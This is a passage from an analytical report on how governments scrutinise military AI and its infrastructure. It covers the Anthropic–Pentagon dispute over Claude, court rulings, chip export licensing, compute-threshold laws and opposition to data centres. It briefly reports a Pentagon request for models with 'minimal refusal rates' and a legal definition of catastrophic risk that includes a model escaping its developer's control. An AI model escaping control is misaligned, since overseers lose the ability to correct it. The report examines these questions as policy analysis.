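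Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either of the limits it was defending, and it would have had great difficulty checking whether military users kept to them. It couldn't see what they typed, and it couldn't change or shut down a model after handing it over. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software couldn't block anything.

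Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that national security depends on it.

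Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording, writing "we are very close here".

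### What OpenAI's wording does

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's statement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the company had rushed. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in the App Store. On 2 March Altman published amendments to the deal.

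The main provision bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance" of Americans. It begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and names several, including the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Tillipman shows how two parts of the wording could weaken the provision, though it looks like the ban Anthropic wanted.

The first is the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks a model to search a million messages for a foreign suspect's contacts, and it returns profiles of 300 Americans. The department could say that it was studying the foreigner and that the profiles were a by-product. The published wording doesn't define "domestic surveillance", so it is unclear whether such by-products count.

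The opening phrase is the second. It may simply add that the law supports the ban, or it may limit the ban to surveillance that the law already forbids. The result depends on which reading is right:

| What the user does | If the phrase supports the ban | If the phrase limits the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors Americans unlawfully | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Monitors Americans in a way government lawyers think is lawful | Forbidden | Allowed |
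| Monitors a foreigner and collects details of Americans along the way | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

Read narrowly, the clause forbids almost nothing that the law doesn't already forbid. Tillipman thinks the rest of the disclosed agreement supports this reading, because it bases its limits on laws and policies that the government interprets. Anthropic wanted a ban that would cover even uses that government lawyers considered lawful.

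The agreement also handles autonomous weapons by pointing to existing policy. If that means Directive 3000.09, OpenAI has tied its limit to a policy that doesn't prohibit such weapons and that the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, but outsiders can't check how that works without the full text. A company spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

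OpenAI relies more on its technical controls. It says the Pentagon can reach its models only through the cloud, OpenAI can run and update software that detects forbidden uses, and staff with security clearances stay involved. If this is accurate, OpenAI's restrictions are worded more loosely than Anthropic's, but OpenAI is better able to enforce them. The Pentagon justified its action against Anthropic partly by saying it feared the company could disable its software during an operation. OpenAI's controls would give it at least as much power to do that.

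It is uncertain how far the Pentagon will tolerate such controls. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract document that calls for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft that OpenAI rejected, but neither has released the final text.

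Even a rejected draft is good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for. The request is understandable in itself, because the public version of ChatGPT refuses to help rank targets for air strikes, and an air force planner would find such a model useless. But someone still has to decide which requests the model should refuse, and the draft would have given OpenAI little say in that decision.

OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February also provides for company engineers to work with combatant commands, and it includes a "System Oversight" section that the government redacted completely. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet released the two companies' agreements for classified networks, which may include one.

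Google made its own classified deal, and about 1,000 of its employees signed a letter against it. In May the Pentagon reached agreements with more firms.

### What the courts examined

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to bring two cases. The results conflict, at least on the surface.

On 27 August, Judge Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that the company didn't meet that definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official policy. The government's only rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but noted that the department was free to choose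 another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers attempts to "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, with or without a bad motive. A company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks could fit that definition even if it fully disclosed the practice.

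Anthropic argued that it could not switch off a model it had delivered. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions for ever. They also saw no retaliation, because in their view Hegseth excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its public advocacy.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deception. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, agrees with her, but it filed a brief supporting Anthropic and has members that sell to the government, so its alarm about the ruling is unsurprising. Still, Henderson identifies a practical problem for any supplier that wants to limit how an army uses its product.

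On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, though only Congress can officially change the name.) Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, only one of the two designations stands.

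The arguments in both courts were about free speech, fair procedure and the meaning of a verb, and most of them would apply equally to a company that sold payroll software. Neither court had to decide whether a language model is reliable enough to recommend targets, so much of the litigation doesn't count as safety scrutiny under the definition used here.

But the California case revealed that cloud companies and the department test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, even though a security authorisation doesn't require such tests. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with earlier results and with human answers. The Pentagon hasn't published the scores, and it is unclear whether the tests include anything as specific as an outdated record about a school.

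The case also showed that a supplier may know little about how its model is used. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike on the school in Minab, he said he didn't know. That answer is consistent with the evidence that the company can't see military prompts.

### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon's order to remove Claude was a rare real test of how replaceable a foundation model is. In March, the Washington Post reported that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the government would use its powers to keep the model until it had a substitute. The department's chief information officer then set a 180-day limit for removing the model, which expired in early September.

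The move took slightly longer than that. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that all of Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October BBC News Mundo reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the change hadn't hindered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

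Michael and Sankar both have reasons to describe the move as easy, since Michael had pushed for it and Sankar's company sells Maven. Michael also said that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he gave no test results, and a fast, popular model can still make more mistakes. Even so, nobody has reported that Maven stopped working, so Claude seems to have been hard to lose overnight but fairly easy to replace within half a year.

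Anthropic's refusal changed which language models the military used in Maven and which limits came with them. It didn't stop the military from using such models, and probably wasn't meant to, since Amodei had offered to help with a handover. Most of the replacement contracts are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether their limits are stronger or weaker in practice.

### Where the attention went

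The record suggests that scrutiny followed how vivid an application was more closely than how much it added to what the military could do, though there are exceptions. Vividness alone would put autonomous weapons first and the office portal last.

| Use of a model | Did the parties disagree about it? | What the military is known to have done | Main forms of scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Yes | Anthropic said its contracts had never included it | Contract dispute, two court cases, street protest |
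| Mass surveillance of Americans | Yes | Anthropic said its contracts had never included it | Contract dispute, two court cases, amendment by OpenAI |
| Recommending targets | No | Reportedly used Claude through Maven in the Iran war | Press reports, letter from members of Congress |
| Office work on GenAI.mil | Only about the terms of access | Offered Gemini from December 2025, then ChatGPT and Grok | Mostly trade press |

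The use of AI to recommend targets was publicly reported. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran for purposes that included "target identification". The Washington Post reported that Claude was proposing targets through Maven, though accounts of its exact role differed. Fox News reported that the military had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict, with people making the final decisions. After Minab, members of Congress asked about the role of AI.

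However, neither side of the contract dispute objected to this use. Anthropic's ban covered lethal autonomous warfare, not systems that propose targets for an officer to approve. The ban would not apply even if a system proposed a thousand targets a day and a tired officer spent only a few seconds on each. Amodei stressed that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. Because the parties agreed about target recommendation, it led to no ultimatum or lawsuit, and reporters had to learn about it from unnamed sources.

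Targeting was probably also the use where language models added the most. The evidence is weak, since it comes from one anonymous official's estimate that they made targeting five times faster. But no comparable figure exists for the two disputed uses, because nobody has shown that the military used Claude for either.

GenAI.mil is harder to judge. It is intended for about 30 times as many users as Maven, so it would be important if it helped each of them even slightly. ChatGPT joined the portal in August 2026 for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, and users can set it up for repetitive jobs such as travel forms (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took him 20 minutes at home with Claude. He couldn't build agents on the portal or connect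 it to his email. Another official won't look at his team's work until it has been through an AI model at least once.

If the first official is typical, the portal adds much less than the same technology does outside the Pentagon, and light scrutiny of travel forms seems about right. But the Pentagon could later add the features he says are missing, and it has already announced that more features will follow. A portal that can act on a logistics officer's emails is a different product from one that drafts them, and the change might not require a new contract.

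On 6 March 2026, demonstrators displayed killer-robot figures in front of the Capitol to oppose OpenAI's Pentagon contract, the clearest sign that people needed something to picture. OpenAI had sold access to a language model, and the company said it had ruled out using the model to direct autonomous weapons. The killer-robot image was already familiar because campaigners in the Geneva talks had used it for more than a decade, and it worked better as a protest display than a list of suggested targets on a screen would have.

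The figures were relevant, though, because autonomous weapons were half of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and people who distrusted OpenAI's wording had reason to bring them up. A prop is also evidence of how campaigners tried to attract attention, not of why anyone paid attention.

OpenAI's amendment is a stronger objection to the vividness explanation. It is the only contract language that public pressure is known to have changed, and it concerned surveillance. A database search is hard to picture, but many of the people who were angry with OpenAI were Americans who used ChatGPT, and they could imagine being under surveillance themselves. Psychologists who count closeness to the person as part of vividness could fit this case into their theory, but they could fit almost any case that way, which makes the theory harder to test.

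### A fight in public

A simpler reading is that the dispute would have been news whatever the company sold. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the US president and defense secretary attacked Anthropic, an American company, on social media, threatened to seize its product, and imposed a penalty that the company says cost it billions of dollars in business.

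The best evidence for this is the contrast with July 2025, when the reaction was slight even though the companies were the same, the announcement mentioned warfighting, and models were already available inside Maven. Claude was no easier to picture by late February 2026. The big change was that two powerful parties had fallen out and were both talking to reporters. Judge Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

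The outside briefs filed in the Washington case support the same conclusion. They came from retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups, trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Some of these filers surely cared about autonomous weapons, but the former judges were probably worried about the limits of executive power rather than the reliability of a language model. Organised interests brought these groups into the case, and for many of them the safety of the technology was probably secondary.

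The treatment of xAI also fits this pattern. Altman told his staff that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted. His opinion of a competitor should be discounted somewhat. But if attention followed danger, a supplier with few limits should have drawn more protest than one that insisted on two limits. No protest against xAI's contract is known to have matched the scale of the one against OpenAI.

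The raid on Venezuela came weeks before the ultimatum, and the bombing of Iran began the day after the deadline passed. Because these vivid events and the public dispute came so close together, either could have put Claude on the front page. A cleaner test would be the case of a model that the military used for targeting without any dispute over its contract.

ChatGPT and Grok replaced Claude in Maven, which still recommends targets. Yet the reports by Vincent, BBC News Mundo and Belfiore that autumn were chiefly about Claude's departure. They included much less about how often the new models make mistakes and whether anyone compared them with Claude before the switch. Three articles are a small sample, but they suggest that reporters followed the dispute and its parties more than how the models were used.

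Vividness may still have influenced what the dispute was about. Anthropic gave sober reasons for its two limits, but one of them covers a category that diplomats and campaigners had already discussed for more than a decade. A supplier that based its limits on what its model added could have asked for a different one, such as a cap on how many proposed targets one officer may approve in an hour, but no supplier is known to have asked for such a cap.

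## Chips and data centres, and what the scrutiny of them is about

AI chips draw government scrutiny even though they are neither visibly dangerous nor close to the harm. They look like any other circuit board, and several other products stand between them and a strike. Exporters have needed US licences to send the most powerful ones to China since October 2022, and by November 2026 officials also wanted to know who was renting time on them in Malaysia. Compute is therefore the hardest case to reconcile with the complaint that infrastructure escapes attention. How much of this attention counts as safety scrutiny depends on whose use of the chips people are worried about.

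### Licences for chips

The Commerce Department issues the licences through its Bureau of Industry and Security. Whether a chip needs one depends mainly on its "total processing performance" (TPP). The formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of steps a second, where each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. By convention, each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

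Under the February 2025 text, a data-centre chip falls into the most strictly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (roughly, TPP divided by area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Officials added the density test in 2023, after Nvidia had designed two chips to comply with the original controls. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials also wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each can match one with 4,800. If each small chip measures 270 square millimetres, its density is 5.93, so it needs a licence too.

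A chip has the same TPP whether its owner designs drugs or missiles. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified controlling such a general product on the grounds that China's policy of joining civilian and military research made it harder to tell which items were for forbidden uses. It therefore required Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips to get a licence, even if they could not determine the end use. Under US procurement rules, by contrast, a cloud service with no stated use in weapons avoids a weapons review, though its eventual use is similarly uncertain.

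In the 2022 rule, officials also wrote that they were worried because China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, to monitor its citizens, and to improve the "speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics". Faster planning is much of what Maven offers US forces. So American officials recognise how much chips add to what an army can do, but they apply the licensing system they built around it to a rival's army.

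Chips have drawn long and steady scrutiny even though they are a dull product, which counts against the idea that scrutiny depends on how vivid a danger is. Closeness to the harm doesn't explain this scrutiny any better. But the controls on chips are only partly safety scrutiny, because their purposes include staying ahead of China as well as preventing harm.

A rule from January 2026 shows this mixture. In December 2025, President Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China if the US government received a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Some of the conditions concern misuse. The buyer must screen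 its own remote customers, and existing bans on military users still apply.

Other conditions protect American supply. Sales to China must not delay American orders, and China may receive at most half as many units of a product as US customers do. The stated aim is partly to keep the destination country's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States. These conditions are about rivalry rather than safety, since the risks of a chip don't depend on how many US customers have bought.

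### Renting the chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to limit this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), works as follows:

- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that will supply significant computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.
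- A data centre that starts supplying such companies later needs a licence too. One that was already doing so has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one if it wants to continue.
- Exporters and data centres must check who owns or controls their customers.
- Exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need licences because of the risk of diversion, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.

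"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s would reach that level. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one. A Chinese company that rented 7 million TPP at each of two sites would exceed it if the sites were linked, but apparently not if they were unconnected.

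American procurement lacks something like the duty to obtain a licence when customers change. Under that duty, if a data centre in Malaysia starts serving a large Chinese customer, the government has to reconsider chips it may have let through years earlier.

The new rule also takes some account of how a system is used. It exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts, because officials thought these didn't pose the same threat. The uses they feared included more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation". Examining these serious harms is partly safety scrutiny, but the licence depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it rents, not on evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

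The rule appeared days after a scandal at Nvidia. According to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang had resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang's resignation lasted 11 days, according to Betz's *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (2026).

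In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the affair. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley called it "long-awaited". Both could be right if officials had long planned the rule and the scandal affected when they issued it.

The history of three bills in Congress supports that reading. The bills would give Congress more power over chip exports, make companies track their chips, and press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) already described a move to put all three into the annual defence bill. In November, *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that lawmakers and advocates thought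 the scandal had improved the bills' chances.

A spy story is easier to picture than a TPP threshold, so vividness may have helped the bills. But the scandal also weakened their main opponent, Nvidia. A former congressional staff member described the company as the biggest opponent of two of the bills, and an advocate for the bills said that siding with Nvidia would now be damaging for the White House. Organised interests explain the scandal's effect at least as well as vividness does.

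On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering legislation. A day later, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to add three chip bills to the defence package. One would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of the H200. Faisal's report comes from a small technology site, so it deserves some caution until Congress publishes the text.

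### Laws that count training compute

Legislators have also used computing power to decide which AI developers have safety duties. They count the total arithmetic operations used to train a model, whereas TPP measures a chip's speed.

| Rule | Threshold, in operations | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's order on AI, 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
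| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶, with fuller duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

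An H200 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost $140 million, so universities and most start-ups fall below the threshold. The 760 H200s that trigger the November export rule would take more than ten years to do the same work. The United States therefore examines Chinese companies' use of compute at a much smaller scale than California examines companies' models.

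The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers can calculate how much compute a model will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. Compute is also hard to hide, because it requires chips, electricity and money. Differences in compute explain most of the differences in performance among the leading models. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models that need closer examination, not as a measure of danger in itself.

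The main argument against a threshold is that it becomes less effective as algorithms and data improve. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, made this case in 2024, noting that small models often beat much larger ones. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, or let a model work on each problem for longer, neither of which adds much to the training total. A company could deliberately stay just under the limit.

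California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, warning that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10²⁶ but asked much less of developers. His change of mind is consistent with Heim and Koessler's view, because an imperfect filter does little damage when it requires developers to publish a safety plan, but more when it exposes them to heavy legal liability.

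The threshold also doesn't account for how a military might use a model. A model that took 10²⁴ operations to train could summarise intelligence reports for a hundred thousand people, and none of these laws would give its developer special duties because of that. They measure the computation used to train a model, which is only loosely related to how much the model helps a particular buyer.

### Catastrophes in the small print

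So capability determines which developers are scrutinised under these laws, but vivid catastrophes are more prominent among the dangers those developers must then look for.

SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The European code of practice for the largest models has a similar list and adds harmful manipulation.

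The strike on the school at Minab killed far more than 50 people, but it would probably fall outside California's definition even if a language model had contributed materially, because officers approved the targets. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. A developer could therefore comply without assessing how often its model misreads an intelligence file.

Biden's order gives more direct evidence that engineered pandemics shaped the thresholds. It set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower than the general one. That could reflect a frightening image or a sensible estimate of capability, since biological models are small and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed all of them.

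The lists don't closely follow how vivid the harms are either. Legislators included billion-dollar cyberattacks, which are hard to picture, but left out autonomous weapons as a category, although campaigners had been publicising them for years. Legislators may instead have chosen harms that a model could help cause almost anywhere and that its developer is well placed to test for, and left harms in medicine, hiring or war to other rules. But those other rules may be missing, as they largely are for the US military's use of language models.

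### Asking cloud customers who they are

A government that wants to know who is training powerful models could ask the companies that rent out the computers. In January 2021, at the end of his first term, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers from using American servers to hide. Biden's 2023 order added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department published a draft regulation in January 2024 but is not known to have issued a final version. The draft's AI provisions lost much of their basis when Trump revoked Biden's order.

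SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify anyone, American or foreign, who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. SB 53 has no such requirement.

Identification rules have advanced further where the customer may be Chinese. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the November rule requires overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. A separate bill to extend export controls to remote access has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate.

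Knowing a customer's name helps against smugglers and shell companies. It would not have changed the Israeli military's use of Azure, because Microsoft already knew who the customer was but, by its own account, did not know what the customer stored. A rule for such cases would have to cover changes in how a known customer uses the service, and none of these proposals does that in general.

### The neighbours

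Data centres have drawn much more public anger than chips. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted $98 billion in the following three months alone. However, most of the $64 billion was delayed rather than blocked, and one very large project can change a quarter's total. The energy news outlet Heatmap used a stricter measure and found that developers cancelled at least 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024.

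Polls also suggest that opposition to data centres has grown. In a Heatmap survey in 2025, 44 per cent of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby, slightly more than said they would oppose one. In March 2026, Gallup found that about seven in ten opposed building AI data centres in their area. The questions differed, so the results don't measure the trend precisely. Fewer of Gallup's respondents, just over half, opposed a nearby nuclear power plant. Nuclear power is the classic example of a dreaded technology, so dread alone doesn't reliably predict what people will accept near their homes.

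Opponents of data centres give mostly practical reasons. In Gallup's survey, they most often mentioned the use of water, electricity and other resources. Water was also the most common complaint in the disputes that Heatmap reviewed, ahead of objections such as higher electricity bills and noise. Supporters usually mention jobs and tax revenue. Hardly any of this is scrutiny of AI safety, although some complaints concern other serious harms. In Memphis, Tennessee, residents objected to air pollution from gas turbines that powered an xAI data centre, but the turbines would emit the same fumes whatever the servers were used for.

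A few politicians have linked data centres to AI safety. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres in December 2025, partly because he said AI was developing too fast for democracy to keep up. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction until Congress passed safeguards, including government safety reviews of AI products before release. The bill has not become law. State proposals have usually focused on electricity, water and land. Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large data centres in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

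The national bill is unusual because it would regulate buildings in order to control what runs inside them. It would also be imprecise, since it would block a new data centre for hospital records as well as one for training the next leading model, while existing centres could keep serving the Pentagon.

Data centres draw more scrutiny than cloud contracts, and legal requirements explain much of the difference. A developer usually needs local permission to build a data centre, so residents can find out about the plan early and object at a hearing before a scheduled vote, but the hearing is about land, water and power lines. A defence ministry that rents more space in a finished data centre needs no permission from outside the government.

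### The harm each form of scrutiny addresses

Compute gets a great deal of scrutiny, some of which tracks capability more directly than any weapons review does. Very little of this scrutiny concerns what a country's own armed forces can do with the chips.

| Form of scrutiny | What sets it off | Harm it mainly addresses | Does it examine US military use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | A chip's performance and destination | A rival state's weapons, surveillance and military planning; loss of the American lead | No |
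| November 2026 rule on remote access | Computing power supplied to companies from embargoed countries | The same, through rented chips | No |
| Compute-threshold laws | Operations used in training, sometimes with revenue | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control of a model | Hardly at all |
| Draft US rule on cloud customers | A foreign customer | Hacking, and foreign training of models that could assist it | No |
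| Local opposition to data centres | A planning application | Higher bills, water use, noise and pollution | No |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill | Construction of a new AI data centre | Unsafe AI products, along with harm to workers, consumers and the environment | Not specifically |

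## Whether suppliers of general-purpose technology deserve lighter scrutiny

Governments closely examine chips that a rival might use but barely examine those their own armed forces will use. Many people who study or sell AI think governments should focus on how it is used and mostly leave the makers of general-purpose products alone. If they are right, light scrutiny of cloud and model contracts is sensible, and critics who say infrastructure gets too little scrutiny are wrong even where they have the facts right.

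An invented contract makes the arguments easier to test. A cloud company sells to a defence ministry, and the work changes over four years:

- In year one, the ministry rents standard storage on the same terms as a bank.
- In year two, it adds the company's ordinary tools for transcribing and translating speech.
- In year three, a newspaper correctly reports that the ministry is storing a whole city's intercepted phone calls and using them to plan unlawful air strikes.
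- In year four, the company's engineers build the ministry a search tool that links callers to one another and ranks them as suspects.

### The case for regulating uses

*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the main argument, that defences against misuse should lie primarily outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the harmful part may be a link that somebody adds later. A model that refused all such requests would mostly frustrate honest users. Email filters work better because they operate where the attack arrives. Storage raises a similar problem, since a recorded phone call is the same kind of file as a recorded lecture.

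Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, made a related argument that year against California's SB 1047. He compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. In 2023 Christina Montgomery, an IBM executive, told a US Senate committee that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI and not the technology itself. Ng had joined Amazon's board and IBM sells models and cloud services, so both had an interest in the outcome. That is a reason to check the argument, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who were working at a university, made it too.

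Suppliers also can't foresee every use. In the first year of the hypothetical contract, the ministry may not know what it will do with the storage in the third. If the company refused to sell to the ministry, a rival could probably provide the same storage within weeks.

Reviewing every customer would be very expensive. Suppose the company has a million customers, 100 of whom commit serious abuses with its products. Reviews take ten hours each, catch 80 per cent of abusers and wrongly flag 1 per cent of other customers. Reviewing everyone would take about 5,600 people a year. They would find 80 abusers and wrongly flag 9,999 other customers, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged customers would be an abuser.

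Now suppose the company reviews only its 200 military and police customers, who include 50 of the abusers. The work takes 2,000 hours, finds 40 abusers and wrongly flags one or two customers. This review misses more abusers than the full review would, but it takes much less work, and nearly all the customers it flags are abusers. The burden of review is therefore a good reason to choose carefully whom to review, but it doesn't justify exempting suppliers. A defence ministry would be among the customers chosen for review from the day it signed.

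The best argument for regulating uses is that reviewers learn the most about a product when it is doing a real job. A general test of the translation tool measures its average error rate, but not how often it mistranslates slang on a bad phone line, whether a fluent speaker checks the result, or what happens to a caller whose words it gets wrong. Testers can find these things out only once the ministry has a specific use for the tool.

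But this argument assumes that somebody reviews how the technology is used. Email filters exist, but military software often gets no review, and the main European and American rules on risky uses of AI exclude most of it. Light scrutiny of suppliers is much easier to defend where scrutiny of users is strong.

### Poison gas, loans and population registers

Courts have often had to decide when a supplier shares the blame for a customer's crimes. They have tended to treat ordinary commerce leniently, as Ng would want, but have disagreed about what counts as ordinary.

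In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a firm that arranged supplies of Zyklon B. The gas was normally used to kill lice, but the SS had used it to murder people at Auschwitz. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947), the court had to be sure that somebody had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it would be used to kill people. The court convicted the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and sentenced both to death. It acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn. The court's legal adviser had said that even if Drosihn knew how the gas was being used, he was not guilty if he had no influence over the supply.

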